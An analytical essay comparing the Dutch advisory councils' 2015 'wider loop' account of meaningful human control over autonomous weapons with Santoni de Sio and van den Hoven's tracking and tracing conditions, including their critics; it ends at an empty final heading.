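# The Delft account of meaningful human control and the Dutch advice on autonomous weapons

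## The Dutch councils' idea of control over the whole targeting process

Meaningful human control is the control that people must keep over a weapon or other autonomous system for its use to be lawful and for someone to be accountable for what it does. Governments, lawyers and philosophers have used the phrase since about 2013, mostly about weapons, but they disagree about what it requires. Two of the more detailed answers come from the Netherlands.

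*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a joint report by two Dutch advisory bodies, advised the government to look for human control in the whole process by which armed forces choose and attack targets. The Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) advises the Dutch government and parliament on foreign policy and defence, and the Advisory Committee on Public International Law (CAVV) advises the government on legal questions. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, instead sets two conditions for such control. The system must respond to the right human reasons ("tracking"), and its actions must be traceable to a person who understands the system and can fairly answer for it ("tracing").

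Both answers are part of a debate over autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets matching preset criteria once a human has deployed them. Opponents doubt that such weapons could follow international humanitarian law, which requires attackers in armed conflict to distinguish military targets from civilians, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions. They also fear a "responsibility gap", in which no human can fairly be blamed for wrongful harm done by a weapon, and many of them think that being killed by a machine violates a person's dignity. A demand for human control addressed all of these worries without first requiring agreement on what "autonomous" means. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019), Amoroso and Tamburrini credit the British NGO Article 36 with putting the phrase "meaningful human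 control" at the centre of the debate, and count its ambiguity among the reasons for its success.

The phrase "meaningful human control" was ambiguous in April 2015, when states met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Of the 32 countries that spoke in the opening debate, 18 expressed interest in the concept, according to *Report on Activities* by Wareham (2015), who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. France called it "too vague", and the United States spoke of "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead. Wareham's campaign considered a requirement of meaningful human control equivalent to a ban on fully autonomous weapons. That same month, two ministers asked the Dutch councils for advice. The councils used the phrase for nearly the opposite purpose, arguing that autonomous weapons had a place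 in the Dutch armed forces as long as humans kept meaningful control. They rejected a moratorium as inexpedient and unfeasible.

### The narrow loop and the wider loop

The "loop" is the decision-making process for selecting and engaging targets. With a human in the loop, a person picks the target and the weapon carries out the attack, as with a guided missile. With a human on the loop, the weapon picks individual targets of a known type while a person watches and can step in, as with the Goalkeeper gun that protects frigates against missiles. The councils concede that this person may be too slow to prevent a wrong engagement and may only be able to switch the system off afterwards.

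When a human is out of the loop, nobody can call off the attack. The standard example is the Israeli Harpy, an unmanned aircraft that flies a search pattern over a designated area and attacks enemy radar installations that meet its criteria. Its operators know the type of target, the area and the time limit, but not which radar it will hit. The councils' 2015 definition of autonomous weapons covered only weapons like the Harpy, because it required that no human could stop an attack once launched. It therefore excluded the Goalkeeper.

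The councils took these categories from the existing literature but objected that "loop" has two meanings. The narrow loop is the weapon's selection and engagement of a target. The wider loop is the whole targeting process, which starts long before launch and in which humans still play the decisive part. A Harpy leaves humans out of the narrow loop only. To leave them out of the wider loop as well, a weapon would have to set its own military objective and decide when and where it is deployed. The councils called only such a weapon "fully autonomous". They thought it unlikely to appear for decades and doubted that any state would want one.

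They describe the wider loop in six steps, following an account of NATO procedure by Mark Roorda:

1. End state and objectives. Commanders set the aims of the operation, which have to fit the legal basis for using force in the first place.
2. Target development. Staff determine which persons and objects are lawful military targets. They also list what nobody may strike, such as hospitals and embassies, and what forces may engage only under restrictions.
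3. Capabilities analysis. Planners match the available weapons to the targets, consider the risk to their own troops and to protected people, and draw up options for the commander.
4. Commander's decision. With a detailed estimate of the likely civilian damage at hand, the commander chooses and assigns the weapon.
5. Mission planning and execution. Planners write the detailed plan, allowing as far as they can for the unexpected, and someone activates the weapon. From this point an autonomous weapon proceeds alone.
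6. Assessment. Staff establish what the attack achieved, what civilian damage it did and whether the forces kept to the law, and make recommendations for later operations.

The councils note that real targeting often moves back and forth between the steps. During this process, humans also set the limits within which the weapon will act: the category of target, whether the task is offensive or defensive, the size of the area, the length of the deployment, and whether the weapon is fixed in place or free to move. The tighter these limits and the calmer the surroundings, the better people can foresee the effects, and the more control they have. They can have a high degree of control even over a weapon that nobody can recall, if it is unlikely to do anything unexpected.

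### The argument of 2015

The councils start from the claim that an autonomous weapon attacks tanks or radars because humans programmed it to attack that type of target. "In reality, the weapon does not make any decisions", they write; it follows human rules in responding to what its sensors detect. (Their wording is less consistent than this idea, since a few lines earlier they had written that the weapon "decides" which target to engage.) The claim is strongest for a weapon whose criteria people have spelled out. It looks weaker for one that recognises targets by machine learning, because nobody has written down the rule it follows. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that such systems are prone to mistakes that a human operator would easily avoid. The councils saw part of this problem. In their view, meaningful control ends once humans can no longer anticipate what a weapon will do or explain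 afterwards what it did, and they wrote that this could happen with weapons that learn and change their own rules.

If the weapon only carries out the decision to use force, humans must make that decision beforehand. A rifleman decides just before firing, but with an autonomous weapon, a commander decides to deploy it and a soldier activates it without either knowing which particular target it will strike. The commander therefore needs to know more in advance: how likely the sensors are to misread a signal, whether the software could produce false targets, and whether civilians are in the area. Uncertainty about the weapon matters less where everything within its reach is a military target.

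From this the councils infer that any evaluation of control should cover the entire targeting process. It is a reasonable inference up to a point. If people take the weightiest decisions early, those decisions must count towards control, but it does not follow that they are enough. Nor can mere human presence in the wider loop sort acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones, because every weapon the councils expected to see for decades would pass. The sorting has to come from the quality of the human decisions. For this the councils adopted three components from a working paper of March 2015 by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank:

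- People make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the use of force is lawful.
- Designers and testers have prepared the weapon for realistic conditions, and its users have the training to deploy it judiciously.

An operator who presses a button whenever it lights up, and knows nothing else, clearly does not satisfy the three components. But an army could satisfy all three before launch, because none of them requires the power to intervene later.

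The councils respond to the fear of an accountability gap by arguing that responsibility shifts from the soldier who aims at a particular target to the commander who deploys the weapon and, potentially, to the person who activates it. Under Dutch criminal law, a commander is liable for a war crime if he or she knowingly accepted a substantial risk that the deployment would lead to it. Using a weapon in a situation it was not designed for, or with badly trained operators, could be enough to make the commander liable. The councils argue that a commander cannot plead afterwards that the weapon was too complex to predict, because such complexity is a reason for restraint before deployment.

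This part of the argument has more weaknesses than its conclusion suggests, and the councils acknowledge some of them. The prevailing scholarly opinion is that the statute of the International Criminal Court does not cover recklessness of this kind. The councils admit that, if this is right, there is an accountability gap at the international level that only national courts can close. Command responsibility does not help either, because a weapon is not a subordinate and nobody can punish it. A weapon may also break the law through a technical failure that nobody had reason to expect. The councils say that this does not differ fundamentally from the failure of any other weapon, which is fair, but they add that the risk grows as systems become more complex. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that if a court cannot establish intent, knowledge or recklessness in anyone, no one is criminally liable,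 even if the act itself amounts to an international crime.

The councils concluded that states need no new law, because meaningful human control already follows from existing rules and from practices such as the targeting process. They wanted states to use it as a benchmark when reviewing new weapons, a duty under article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (after which the NGO is named), and they proposed an interpretative guide with best practices. Their advice rested on a forecast that looked chiefly ten years ahead, to October 2025, and they advised the government to revisit the report after five years.

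### Control over each attack

The NGO Article 36 wanted human control over individual attacks. Its director argued in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014* (Nash, 2014) that this control is necessary because the law requires commanders to judge the legality of attacks case by case. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which campaigns for a ban, asked for more. It wanted a commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", to be able to react to changes since the attack was planned, and to have a quick way to suspend or abort it.

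The councils replied that humans have used weapons without perfect, real-time knowledge of the target area since the invention of the catapult, and that only modern weapons allow anyone to redirect a projectile or abort an attack in flight. By ICRAC's standard, hardly any weapon in history would have been under meaningful control. This argument answers ICRAC fairly well but Article 36 less well, because a catapult's crew, however poor their view, chose what to aim at each time they released it, while a Harpy's operators do not choose the target of each attack.

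How far the councils differ from the NGO Article 36 depends largely on what counts as one attack. The councils explain that when a commander weighs civilian harm against military advantage, the law treats a series of directly related attacks as a single one. It also forbids treating an area as one military target when it holds only a few scattered targets among a concentration of civilians. On that reading, a commander who sends a weapon over an enemy radar belt for a short time might well have judged an individual attack, but one who sends it over a city for a day has not. The councils repeat Article 36's list of what weakens control: longer operation, a wider area, broader target parameters, and more people and objects that match them. They also repeat its example of a weapon that seeks vehicles by heat and shape and finds a school bus. They give no limit on duration or area.

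Amoroso and Tamburrini, who wrote for ICRAC, criticize this openness and call the "wider loop" approach overly permissive. They say it may work for deliberate targeting, where forces know in advance that a target exists and where it is, but find it largely unhelpful for dynamic targeting, the pursuit of targets that turn up during an operation. Their worst case is a weapon that loiters for a long time in search of a target while civilians move about below. The conditions under which a commander approved the launch may no longer hold, and the state still owes those civilians a duty of care that none of its agents can carry out. In the same year, the International Committee of the Red Cross also told states that control "in the wider loop" does not adequately capture what humanitarian law requires.

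Amoroso and Tamburrini list two researchers, Roorda and Merel Ekelhof, alongside the councils as sources for the approach. Ekelhof attended the meetings of the councils' committee as an observer while she was a doctoral student, and her 2018 article examines human control by looking at the military targeting process.

Their own proposal ranks human control on five levels. At the highest level a human selects the target and starts the attack, and at the lowest a program does both, based on goals that people set when they planned or activated the mission. The lowest level is in effect what the councils call an autonomous weapon. They would make the two highest levels the default, allow agreed exceptions, such as human supervision with a veto for missile defence, and rule out the lowest level entirely.

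The councils' position has a fair amount of merit, because they never treated a decision at the planning stage as permission for whatever follows. They considered deployment unlawful without sufficient certainty that the attack will respect the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution. They also considered it unjustified if nobody can quantify the effect on civilians beforehand, and risky wherever the situation changes fast. They expected few situations in which anyone could use such weapons responsibly. A loitering weapon over a populated area would fail both their test and their critics'. The critics also accept the councils' main premise for deliberate targeting, where they write that humans have already taken the targeting decisions at the planning stage. But they still want a person to confirm that nothing has changed.

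That last demand concerns the weakest point in the Dutch position. In their chapter on the law, the councils write that attackers must suspend or cancel an attack once it becomes clear that the target is no longer legitimate or that the harm to civilians will be excessive. Yet they define an autonomous weapon as one that nobody can stop after launch. Restraint beforehand makes it less likely that an attack will need to be stopped, but when one does, nobody can stop it. The councils mention a fail-safe that would switch off a malfunctioning weapon, which could help with technical faults but not if a bus drives into the target area. The wider loop is better guidance on when to deploy than its critics allow, but as a definition of control it leaves out the time after launch, which those critics care about most.

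### The Delft part in the 2015 advice

The councils consulted four experts: Van den Hoven, Leon Kester of the research organisation TNO, the cognitive scientist Max Louwerse of Tilburg University and Miriam Struyk of the peace organisation PAX. Although they consulted Struyk, the councils rejected the preventive ban that PAX (2015) was arguing for in the same year. Dan Saxon, who observed the committee's meetings along with Ekelhof, had already spoken at Delft University of Technology's *robowar responsibility* (2014), a workshop that Santoni de Sio helped to organise. These contacts show only that the two circles knew each other.

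The citation in the chapter on control is firmer evidence. It refers to a presentation by van den Hoven, Phil Robichaud and Santoni de Sio titled *Why the Future Needs Us Today: Moral Responsibility and Engineering Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Van den Hoven spoke in Geneva on 17 April 2015, on a panel about transparency that appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts*. According to Wareham's one-sentence summary, he urged "value-sensitive" design, in which engineers build moral considerations into a technology from the start, and thought it unrealistic to expect technology to make moral assessments as humans do. He had already applied this approach to military robots. The abstract of a lecture he gave for the Tech Policy Lab in Seattle covers both value-sensitive design and the moral questions that arise when drones without clear accountability cause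 unintended deaths.

The councils took a narrower point from the presentation. They credit the three Delft authors with stressing "morally responsible engineering" and with the idea that allocating responsibility is an important part of the design process. The councils' reason is that when a long and complex mission involves several people and ends in a violation of the law, it can be hard to work out afterwards who was responsible. They repeat the phrase in their seventh recommendation, that the government should see to morally responsible engineering at the design stage when it procures autonomous weapons.

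The advice credits Delft only with an idea about design, which belongs to the last of the three components, and not with the wider loop, the components themselves or the denial of an accountability gap. The councils do write that accountability can always be "traced back to a human action", three years before the Delft paper on tracing, but they are discussing the decision to deploy and cite no philosopher, so attributing the wording to Delft would be guesswork. If anything, the design idea borrowed from Delft is hard to reconcile with that claim. The councils' lawyers could always point to a commander who decided to deploy, but in the passage on engineering the councils concede that, after a long mission involving many people, finding the responsible person may be difficult unless the designers have provided for it.

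## Tracking: does the system respond to the right human reasons?

The Dutch councils located human control in the steps of a military procedure, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drew on the philosophy of moral responsibility, where the question is what it takes to be in control of one's own actions. They thought the weapons debate needed this because the obvious definitions of control are too weak. A person can be in the loop and still have no influence on the most morally important part of the process, or have too little information to use the influence they do have. Deliberately setting off an attack is not enough either, because the operator may not understand what the machine can do or may be in no state to respond properly to the situation. Criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so if a government simply names someone as responsible, the charge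 may be both unfair and hard to prove.

### Guidance control

The Delft account starts from compatibilism, the view that people can be morally responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary, perhaps deterministic, causes. The rival views suit the problem badly. Libertarians in the free will debate tie responsibility to a special human power to escape such causes. No machine has that power, so a libertarian may have to conclude that human responsibility disappears whenever people hand a decision to a machine. Free will sceptics think that nobody is ever responsible, which leaves no responsibility for human control to preserve. Older compatibilists such as Hobbes and Hume required only that an action come from the person's own desires and intentions, but the actions of someone with a serious mental disorder can meet that standard too. Recent compatibilists therefore require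 a capacity for rational control. The Delft authors take no side in the general debate and borrow John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's influential 1998 version of this view.

Fischer and Ravizza call the control that responsibility requires "guidance control". A person has it over an action if the mechanism behind the action (roughly, the way the person came to act) is moderately responsive to reasons and is the person's own. A mechanism is responsive if, in a wide enough range of circumstances, a person acting on it would recognise a strong reason to act or not to act and would follow it. An agoraphobic may agree that he ought to rescue someone he sees in the street, at no serious risk to himself, but stay indoors because of his phobia. A person who has taken a potent drug through no fault of her own may go ahead with an action despite strong reasons to stop. Neither has guidance control,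 although the behaviour comes from the person's own mind in both cases. The other circumstances serve only to show what the actual mechanism is like, so a person does not need to be able to bring them about.

The second part of guidance control excludes people whose mechanism for responding to reasons is not their own, such as victims of brainwashing. To own the mechanism, people must see that their decisions affect the world and that others may react to them morally because of it, and they must have proper evidence for both beliefs. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision. The authors derived tracking from the first part of guidance control and tracing from the second. Tracing is the condition that some human understands the system and can answer for it.

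Fischer and Ravizza wrote about a single human mind. To apply their account to weapons, the Delft authors draw on the idea in cognitive science that human thinking extends into tools and surroundings, and they treat the weapon as part of the mechanism through which people act. A weapon that does not respond to its users' reasons is then comparable to the agoraphobic's phobia, because in both cases a human causes what happens but has no rational control over it.

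### Nozick's two conditionals

"Responsive to reasons" is still a vague requirement for a machine. The Delft account makes it more exact using Robert Nozick's 1981 theory of knowledge, which deals with beliefs that are justified but true only by luck. In its example, a viewer sees Roger Federer serve for the match in the Wimbledon final against Rafael Nadal, switches off and concludes that Federer has won. In fact rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final between the same players. Play later resumed and Federer did win. The viewer had good grounds and was right, but his belief was not knowledge, because he would have held it even if Federer had lost.

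Nozick therefore required a belief to follow the truth in situations that did not arise as well as in the one that did. For a military system that has to detect whether children are present at a target, this gives two conditionals:

- If there were no children, the system would not register any.
- If there were children, the system would register them.

A good record so far does not establish either conditional. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven show this with an image classifier, described by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in 2016, that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It sorted new pictures correctly, but it was responding to the snow, which was present in most of the wolf pictures and absent from the husky pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf, so it fails the first conditional (if the animal were not a wolf, the system would not register one). It would presumably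 have missed a wolf on grass and failed the second as well. The authors do not demand perfection, and they accept systems that work with probabilities, but they require a system to get the answer right across a wide variety of possible situations.

The Delft account requires the system to follow the moral reasons of the people concerned as well as the facts. It must put those reasons into effect, so that its behaviour would change if they changed. If the figures at the target are not children but young men carrying explosives, whom the attackers may in principle treat as a lawful target, the system should register the difference. If that difference gives the humans reason to change their plans, the system should act on the new plan. On this account, a system under meaningful human control is "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances,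 however many layers of software and hardware lie between a person and the final effect. The "system" includes the human operators and their interfaces as well as the machine.

### The school bus

This test can be applied to the school bus example in the councils' 2015 report, which involves a weapon that seeks vehicles by heat and shape. If the relevant fact is that the object ahead is a military vehicle, the second conditional may well hold, since the weapon would register a military vehicle with a warm engine. But the first fails, because if the object were a bus, which is also warm and shaped like a vehicle, the weapon would still register a target. The weapon therefore fails to track the commander's reasons too. The commander has a reason to destroy enemy vehicles and a far stronger reason to spare a bus full of children, but the weapon would behave the same way towards both.

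Engineers could look for a better sensor, or people could change the weapon's surroundings. On the Delft account, a self-driving car that cannot safely deal with cyclists and pedestrians may still be under meaningful human control if it has a lane to itself. Similarly, a commander could confine the weapon to an area that has no civilian vehicles and that none could easily enter. The weapon would not register anything there other than a military vehicle, such as a rock, a tent or a goat, as a target. The first conditional would then be true without any change to the sensor.

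It matters whether civilian vehicles could easily enter the area, because the conditional concerns what would happen if circumstances were somewhat different. An area that happens to be empty at launch does not qualify if a busy road runs through it. The councils mention a better candidate, the South Korean SGR-A1 sentry robot, which can fire on people by itself. It stands in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, which is closed to civilians, and it holds its fire when an infiltrator raises his arms. The councils also expected that deployments on the high seas, under water, in the air or in sparsely populated areas would generally meet the requirements of humanitarian law. Duration matters too, because a civilian vehicle is more likely to enter the area during a longer flight. The limits on area, time and type of target that the councils rely on can therefore directly help a system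 meet the tracking condition.

Confining the weapon to a closed area improves tracking if the system includes the people who choose and close the area. The weapon alone tracks no more than it did before. It still responds to heat and shape, and the husky classifier would look reliable too if people showed it only wolves in snow and huskies on grass. But nobody had arranged for the wolves to stand in snow, whereas in a closed area people deliberately maintain the link between a warm, vehicle-shaped object and a military target, and they can hold the weapon back if the link breaks. The Delft authors can accept this because they count operators as part of the system. They were pessimistic about the weapons of their day and thought that a weapon that starts attacks unsupervised in an "unstructured environment" is not under meaningful human control, but closing an area gives the environment structure.

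This arrangement can easily fail after launch. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partially automated driving, uses the term "moral operational design domain" for the conditions within which a system should track human reasons. When a car leaves that domain, control and responsibility should pass properly to a human, but no one can take over a weapon that nobody can recall. If a bus enters the area after all, the weapon no longer tracks the facts, and if the enemy surrenders an hour after launch, it no longer tracks the commander's reasons. The confinement has to make both events unlikely until the weapon's time runs out.

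### An unlawful attack under human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven test their account on a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the law of armed conflict and uses it anyway, in an unlawful attack that brings her a military advantage. They argue that the case satisfies both conditions. The commander understands the weapon and is clearly culpable for what it does. The weapon also follows her reasons, although they are bad, because it responds to exactly the features of its surroundings that she wants it to. They conclude that meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

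The councils would also hold this commander liable. They wrote that ordinary criminal law covers leaders who deploy autonomous weapons to commit international crimes, and that how someone programmed the weapon can help prove intent. Yet their chapter on ethics stated that under meaningful human control "ethical issues will not give rise to any serious problems". Their reasons were that humans in the wider loop decide to use force, which makes the force intentional, and that controlled autonomous weapons can even help limit civilian casualties. The unlawful attack is also intentional, so the first reason gives their claim little support.

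The councils described control as a way to facilitate compliance with the law, and did not believe that it guarantees lawful use. Compliance, in their view, depends in the end on the people who decide. They could rightly reply that the law forbids the commander's attack however much control she has, but they would then be crediting the law with what their sentence credits to control. They also open their chapter by warning that a lawful act is not always an appropriate one.

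PAX (2015), in its reply to the councils that November, wrote that autonomous weapons raise ethical and moral questions above all, and asked whether we want to hand decisions over life and death to machines. Tracking does not settle that question, because anyone who thinks it wrong in principle for a machine to kill will object even to a weapon that responds to every relevant reason. Not everyone who appeals to human dignity goes that far. The councils report that Christof Heyns, the UN expert who had called for a moratorium, saw some promise in treating the restriction of a weapon to a clearly defined area and a limited time as a form of human control.

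### Whose reasons, and how much responsiveness?

The unlawful attack also exposes a problem with the word "relevant". When the Delft authors agree with critics that current weapons fail the tracking condition, they take the relevant reasons to be those of humanitarian law, but when they discuss the commander, they mean the reasons she happens to act on. Her weapon fails by the first standard, while many terrible weapons would pass by the second.

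Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that their definition does not specify whose reasons a system should track, except that they must be human. A system that does not always follow its operator's reasons may still be under control if it sufficiently follows those of its designers, or of the legislators who set its rules. They do not specify how much responsiveness is sufficient either. They say both questions depend on the setting, and designers have to settle them before building anything. A self-driving car should follow all the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but not one driver's peculiar reading of them, and it does not need to be designed to follow the laws of war. A care robot should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. This is a sensible answer for cars, because a public authority has written most of the rules. With weapons, however,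 two governments could both accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whether the Harpy meets it, because they disagree about which reasons are relevant.

Later work has made some progress on degrees of responsiveness. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts the Delft account to scientific research and treats control as a continuum. That is plausible, but a commander deciding whether to launch still needs a threshold. *CARE-Drive* (2026) offers a way to measure tracking. It tests whether the driving decisions of a vision language model, an AI model that processes images and text, respond systematically to explicit human reasons, using only the model's inputs and outputs. Such a test can show how responsive a system is, but not how responsive it ought to be. It would also miss a flaw like the husky classifier's unless someone thought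 to include a husky in the snow.

In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) addressed whose reasons count by trying to order reasons and agents by their relation to the system's behaviour. They did this for cars that can switch between manual and automated driving. When such a car steers right, the driver's intention to steer right explains it, but so do her intention to leave the motorway, her plan to get home and her wish to be rested for work the next day. "Proximal" reasons are simpler and closer in time to the action, while "distal" reasons are broader and more remote. The distinction matters because a car can brake and merge exactly as it should and still fail to follow the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly, as Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*.

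With a weapon, the intention to strike a particular vehicle is proximal, while the aim of the operation and the state's commitment to humanitarian law are distal. Much of what people decide in the wider loop therefore lies towards the distal end. The scale could help designers notice reasons they would otherwise overlook, but they cannot use it to determine which reason should take priority when an order to strike conflicts with a duty to spare civilians.

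In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022), also a philosopher at Delft, found a more basic problem, which is that the tracking condition does not distinguish between two meanings of "reason". A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, on one influential view a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. Veluwenkamp points out that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio fill their scale with intentions, plans and values, which are not strictly reasons at all, and that people can have both kinds of reason at any distance from the action. In war, if a commander mistakes a bus carrying children for a troop carrier, she has a motivating reason to attack it, and a weapon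 that followed her intentions would do so even though the children are a normative reason not to.

He argues from guidance control that tracking has to concern normative reasons. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons, namely an irresistible desire and the belief that the drug will satisfy it, but she lacks control because she cannot respond to her good reasons for stopping. He concludes that Fischer and Ravizza must mean normative reasons, and that the Delft account must too, since it relies on theirs for its plausibility. This seems right, and it overturns half of the Delft verdict on the unlawful attack. The presence of civilians is a reason against the attack whatever the commander wants, so a weapon that cannot respond to it fails the tracking condition. The commander is still culpable, because she could have responded to that reason herself and chose not to.

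The normative reading has its own problem, because some moral theories hold that all reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that a reason for one person is equally a reason for anyone else. Classical utilitarianism is the best-known example. If an action would produce the most happiness, the operator, the designer and the general all have the same reason to favour it. Several proponents of the Delft account wanted tracking to help show who is responsible for a system, because they thought the people whose reasons it follows are the ones in control. If everyone shares the same reasons, tracking cannot identify those people. Veluwenkamp describes three possible responses. Defenders of the account can deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which means rejecting a popular family of moral theories. They can return to motivating reasons, but then they lose the support of the theories of responsibility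 they started from. Or they can stop using tracking to assign responsibility and leave that to tracing, which is the solution he prefers.

Baum and colleagues replied to him in September 2026, in a paper about AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They agree that the reasons must be normative but argue that these reasons reach the system through somebody's role. Their example is an AI secretary for the head of a research group. The duty to keep unpublished work confidential may rest on reasons that anyone would share, but it binds the head as a member of her institution, so a secretary that respects it is tracking her reasons. This answer suits armed forces rather well, since law and rank give commanders explicit duties. But Baum and colleagues acknowledge that it works only where someone holds such a role, and that one person's roles can conflict. A weapon involves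 designers, commanders and legislators, and appealing to their roles does not by itself settle whose reasons should prevail.

Veluwenkamp's solution makes the tracking condition less demanding and fits the weapon cases better. Tracking then requires only that a weapon, where people use it, responds to the facts that count for or against an attack, such as a bus on the road. Whether anyone can answer for the result depends on tracing. The commander of the unlawful attack can answer for it even though her weapon didn't respond to any of the facts that should have stopped her.

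## Tracing: does someone understand the system and answer for it?

Tracing takes its name from a familiar problem in the theory of responsibility. A drunk driver who causes a serious accident may be too incapacitated at the time to meet any sensible condition for responsibility. People still blame him, because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive and might cause an accident. His responsibility traces back to that choice. If somebody had tampered with his brakes or secretly drugged his tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

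Philosophers mostly use tracing to connect the earlier and later actions of one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to cases with several people and with machines that do part of the work. Their example is an airline pilot whose aircraft has a collision avoidance system that steers it away from other aircraft that come dangerously close. In a split-second emergency, the pilot normally defers to the system. He can override it, and there are rules on when he should, for instance when the pilot of the other aircraft is obviously overriding his own system. A pilot whose equipment leaves him no way to avoid a collision may still be responsible if he could have checked beforehand whether the equipment would let him do his duty, but didn't.

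No pilot can check everything himself, so he relies on engineers, inspectors, mechanics and administrators, who have a duty to ensure that he can fulfil his own duties. If one of them fails and the pilot is not at fault, responsibility may trace past him to that person, or to designers who did not properly understand what they were building. Designers are also obliged not to make the user's own checks impossible or unduly difficult.

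The tracing condition combines this idea with the part of guidance control that requires people to own the mechanism they act from. Among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, there must be at least one person who meets two requirements:

- This person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- This person also understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to them morally because of what the system does and the role they occupy.

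The same person must meet both requirements. It is not enough for an engineer to know every limit of a weapon while a general accepts every consequence of using it. The Delft account includes this condition so that people along the chain are able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as to ensure that someone can be blamed after an accident. A person who knows about a danger but considers it someone else's responsibility may do nothing about it.

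### Roorda's central decision

The Delft authors use the tracing condition mainly to answer Mark Roorda, whose account of NATO procedure the councils had followed. Roorda wrote in *NATO's Targeting Process* (2015) that the debate was too concerned with whether machines could tell soldiers from civilians or weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Humanitarian law requires the effects of an attack to be lawful, whether this results from the weapon's own abilities or from how people use it. No rule requires the weapon itself to make these judgements.

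Roorda argues that every weapon has a point after which humans can no longer influence its direct violent effects. For a sniper, it comes when he pulls the trigger. For a cruise missile that operators can reprogram in flight, it comes after launch, once reprogramming is no longer feasible. For a platform that searches an area for enemy tanks, it comes at launch, possibly long before the platform fires at anything. Roorda calls the decision to pass this point the central decision, and a human always makes it.

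Most of the targeting process precedes that decision, and NATO's highest political body approves the broad sets of targets before the process starts. Whoever makes the central decision must know at least five things: the present situation, how the weapon will probably function, how the situation may change before it takes effect, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the law and the orders require. Anyone who is not convinced that the effects will stay within those requirements should postpone or cancel. They can also reduce the area or the duration, set up a perimeter, test the weapon further or choose a different one. Roorda concludes that humans remain in control of such a weapon even if no one is involved at the moment of attack, and that the central decision directly triggers human responsibility.

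NATO's existing procedure fits some of these attacks better than others. According to Roorda, forces that come across a target staff have not yet analysed in detail must collect more data and get approval before they engage it. A platform that hunts for tanks by itself skips that step. Roorda in effect moves the approval to the time of launch, and he lists avoiding such situations among the possible safeguards. A force that wanted to use the platform this way would therefore have to adapt the procedure.

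Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept much of Roorda's argument. Other critics of autonomous weapons, such as Peter Asaro, hold that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Like Roorda, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, because they think people can control an outcome through technology and from a distance in time and space. They also agree that law and rank help to create control, since whether someone can fairly answer for an outcome depends partly on their place in a recognised system of duties. They even call such a system necessary. But they reject an assumption they find in Roorda, that present practices will be enough to keep any future weapon under control.

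Roorda was somewhat more careful. He claimed that autonomous weapons may be lawful in many situations if states follow steps like NATO's, but acknowledged that commanders may find it harder to know how a weapon will respond if it runs on millions of lines of code. He even expected that commanders would, paradoxically, restrict the most sophisticated weapons most tightly because they understand them least. This would be a good safeguard if commanders always knew how little they understood, so the Delft criticism is most convincing when they do not know this.

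### What a general would have to know

In 2018 the Delft authors doubted that commanders could meet either half of the tracing condition. On the first half they rely on Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia tribunal. Saxon expected autonomous weapons to "increase the demands on the General's already taxed mental capacity". Before deploying one, a general would have to answer six questions:

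1. How do the weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power compare with those of a weapon that humans operate, and might there be civilians in the area?
2. Can the weapon comply with humanitarian law in this particular battlespace?
3. Does the mission, or what is likely to happen during it, call for closer human supervision?
4. Could the general or the staff deactivate the weapon immediately if they had to?
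5. How robust is its software, and could the enemy tamper with it or take it over?
6. How well do its operators or monitors, if it has any, know the technology, the operation and the law?

Most of these questions would fit under Roorda's five headings, so he and the Delft authors largely agree about what a commander must know. They differ on how safe it is to assume that the commander will know it. Official procedures can require a general to assess the software's robustness, but they don't ensure that the general can do it. Saxon also warned that the military advantage of speed may influence how much human judgment armed forces consider necessary. The answer to the fourth question is always no for the weapons that the councils defined as autonomous in 2015, which makes the answers to the other five more important.

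On the second half of the condition, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an argument by Saxon and others that people who increasingly depend on computers for their decisions may feel less responsible for the consequences. A commander could then have a strict legal duty to answer for a weapon without regarding its actions as their own. The Delft authors give no measurements of this effect among commanders. The argument is plausible enough to justify testing commanders for the effect, but it does not establish that they generally feel less responsible.

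### Programmers who know and commanders who care

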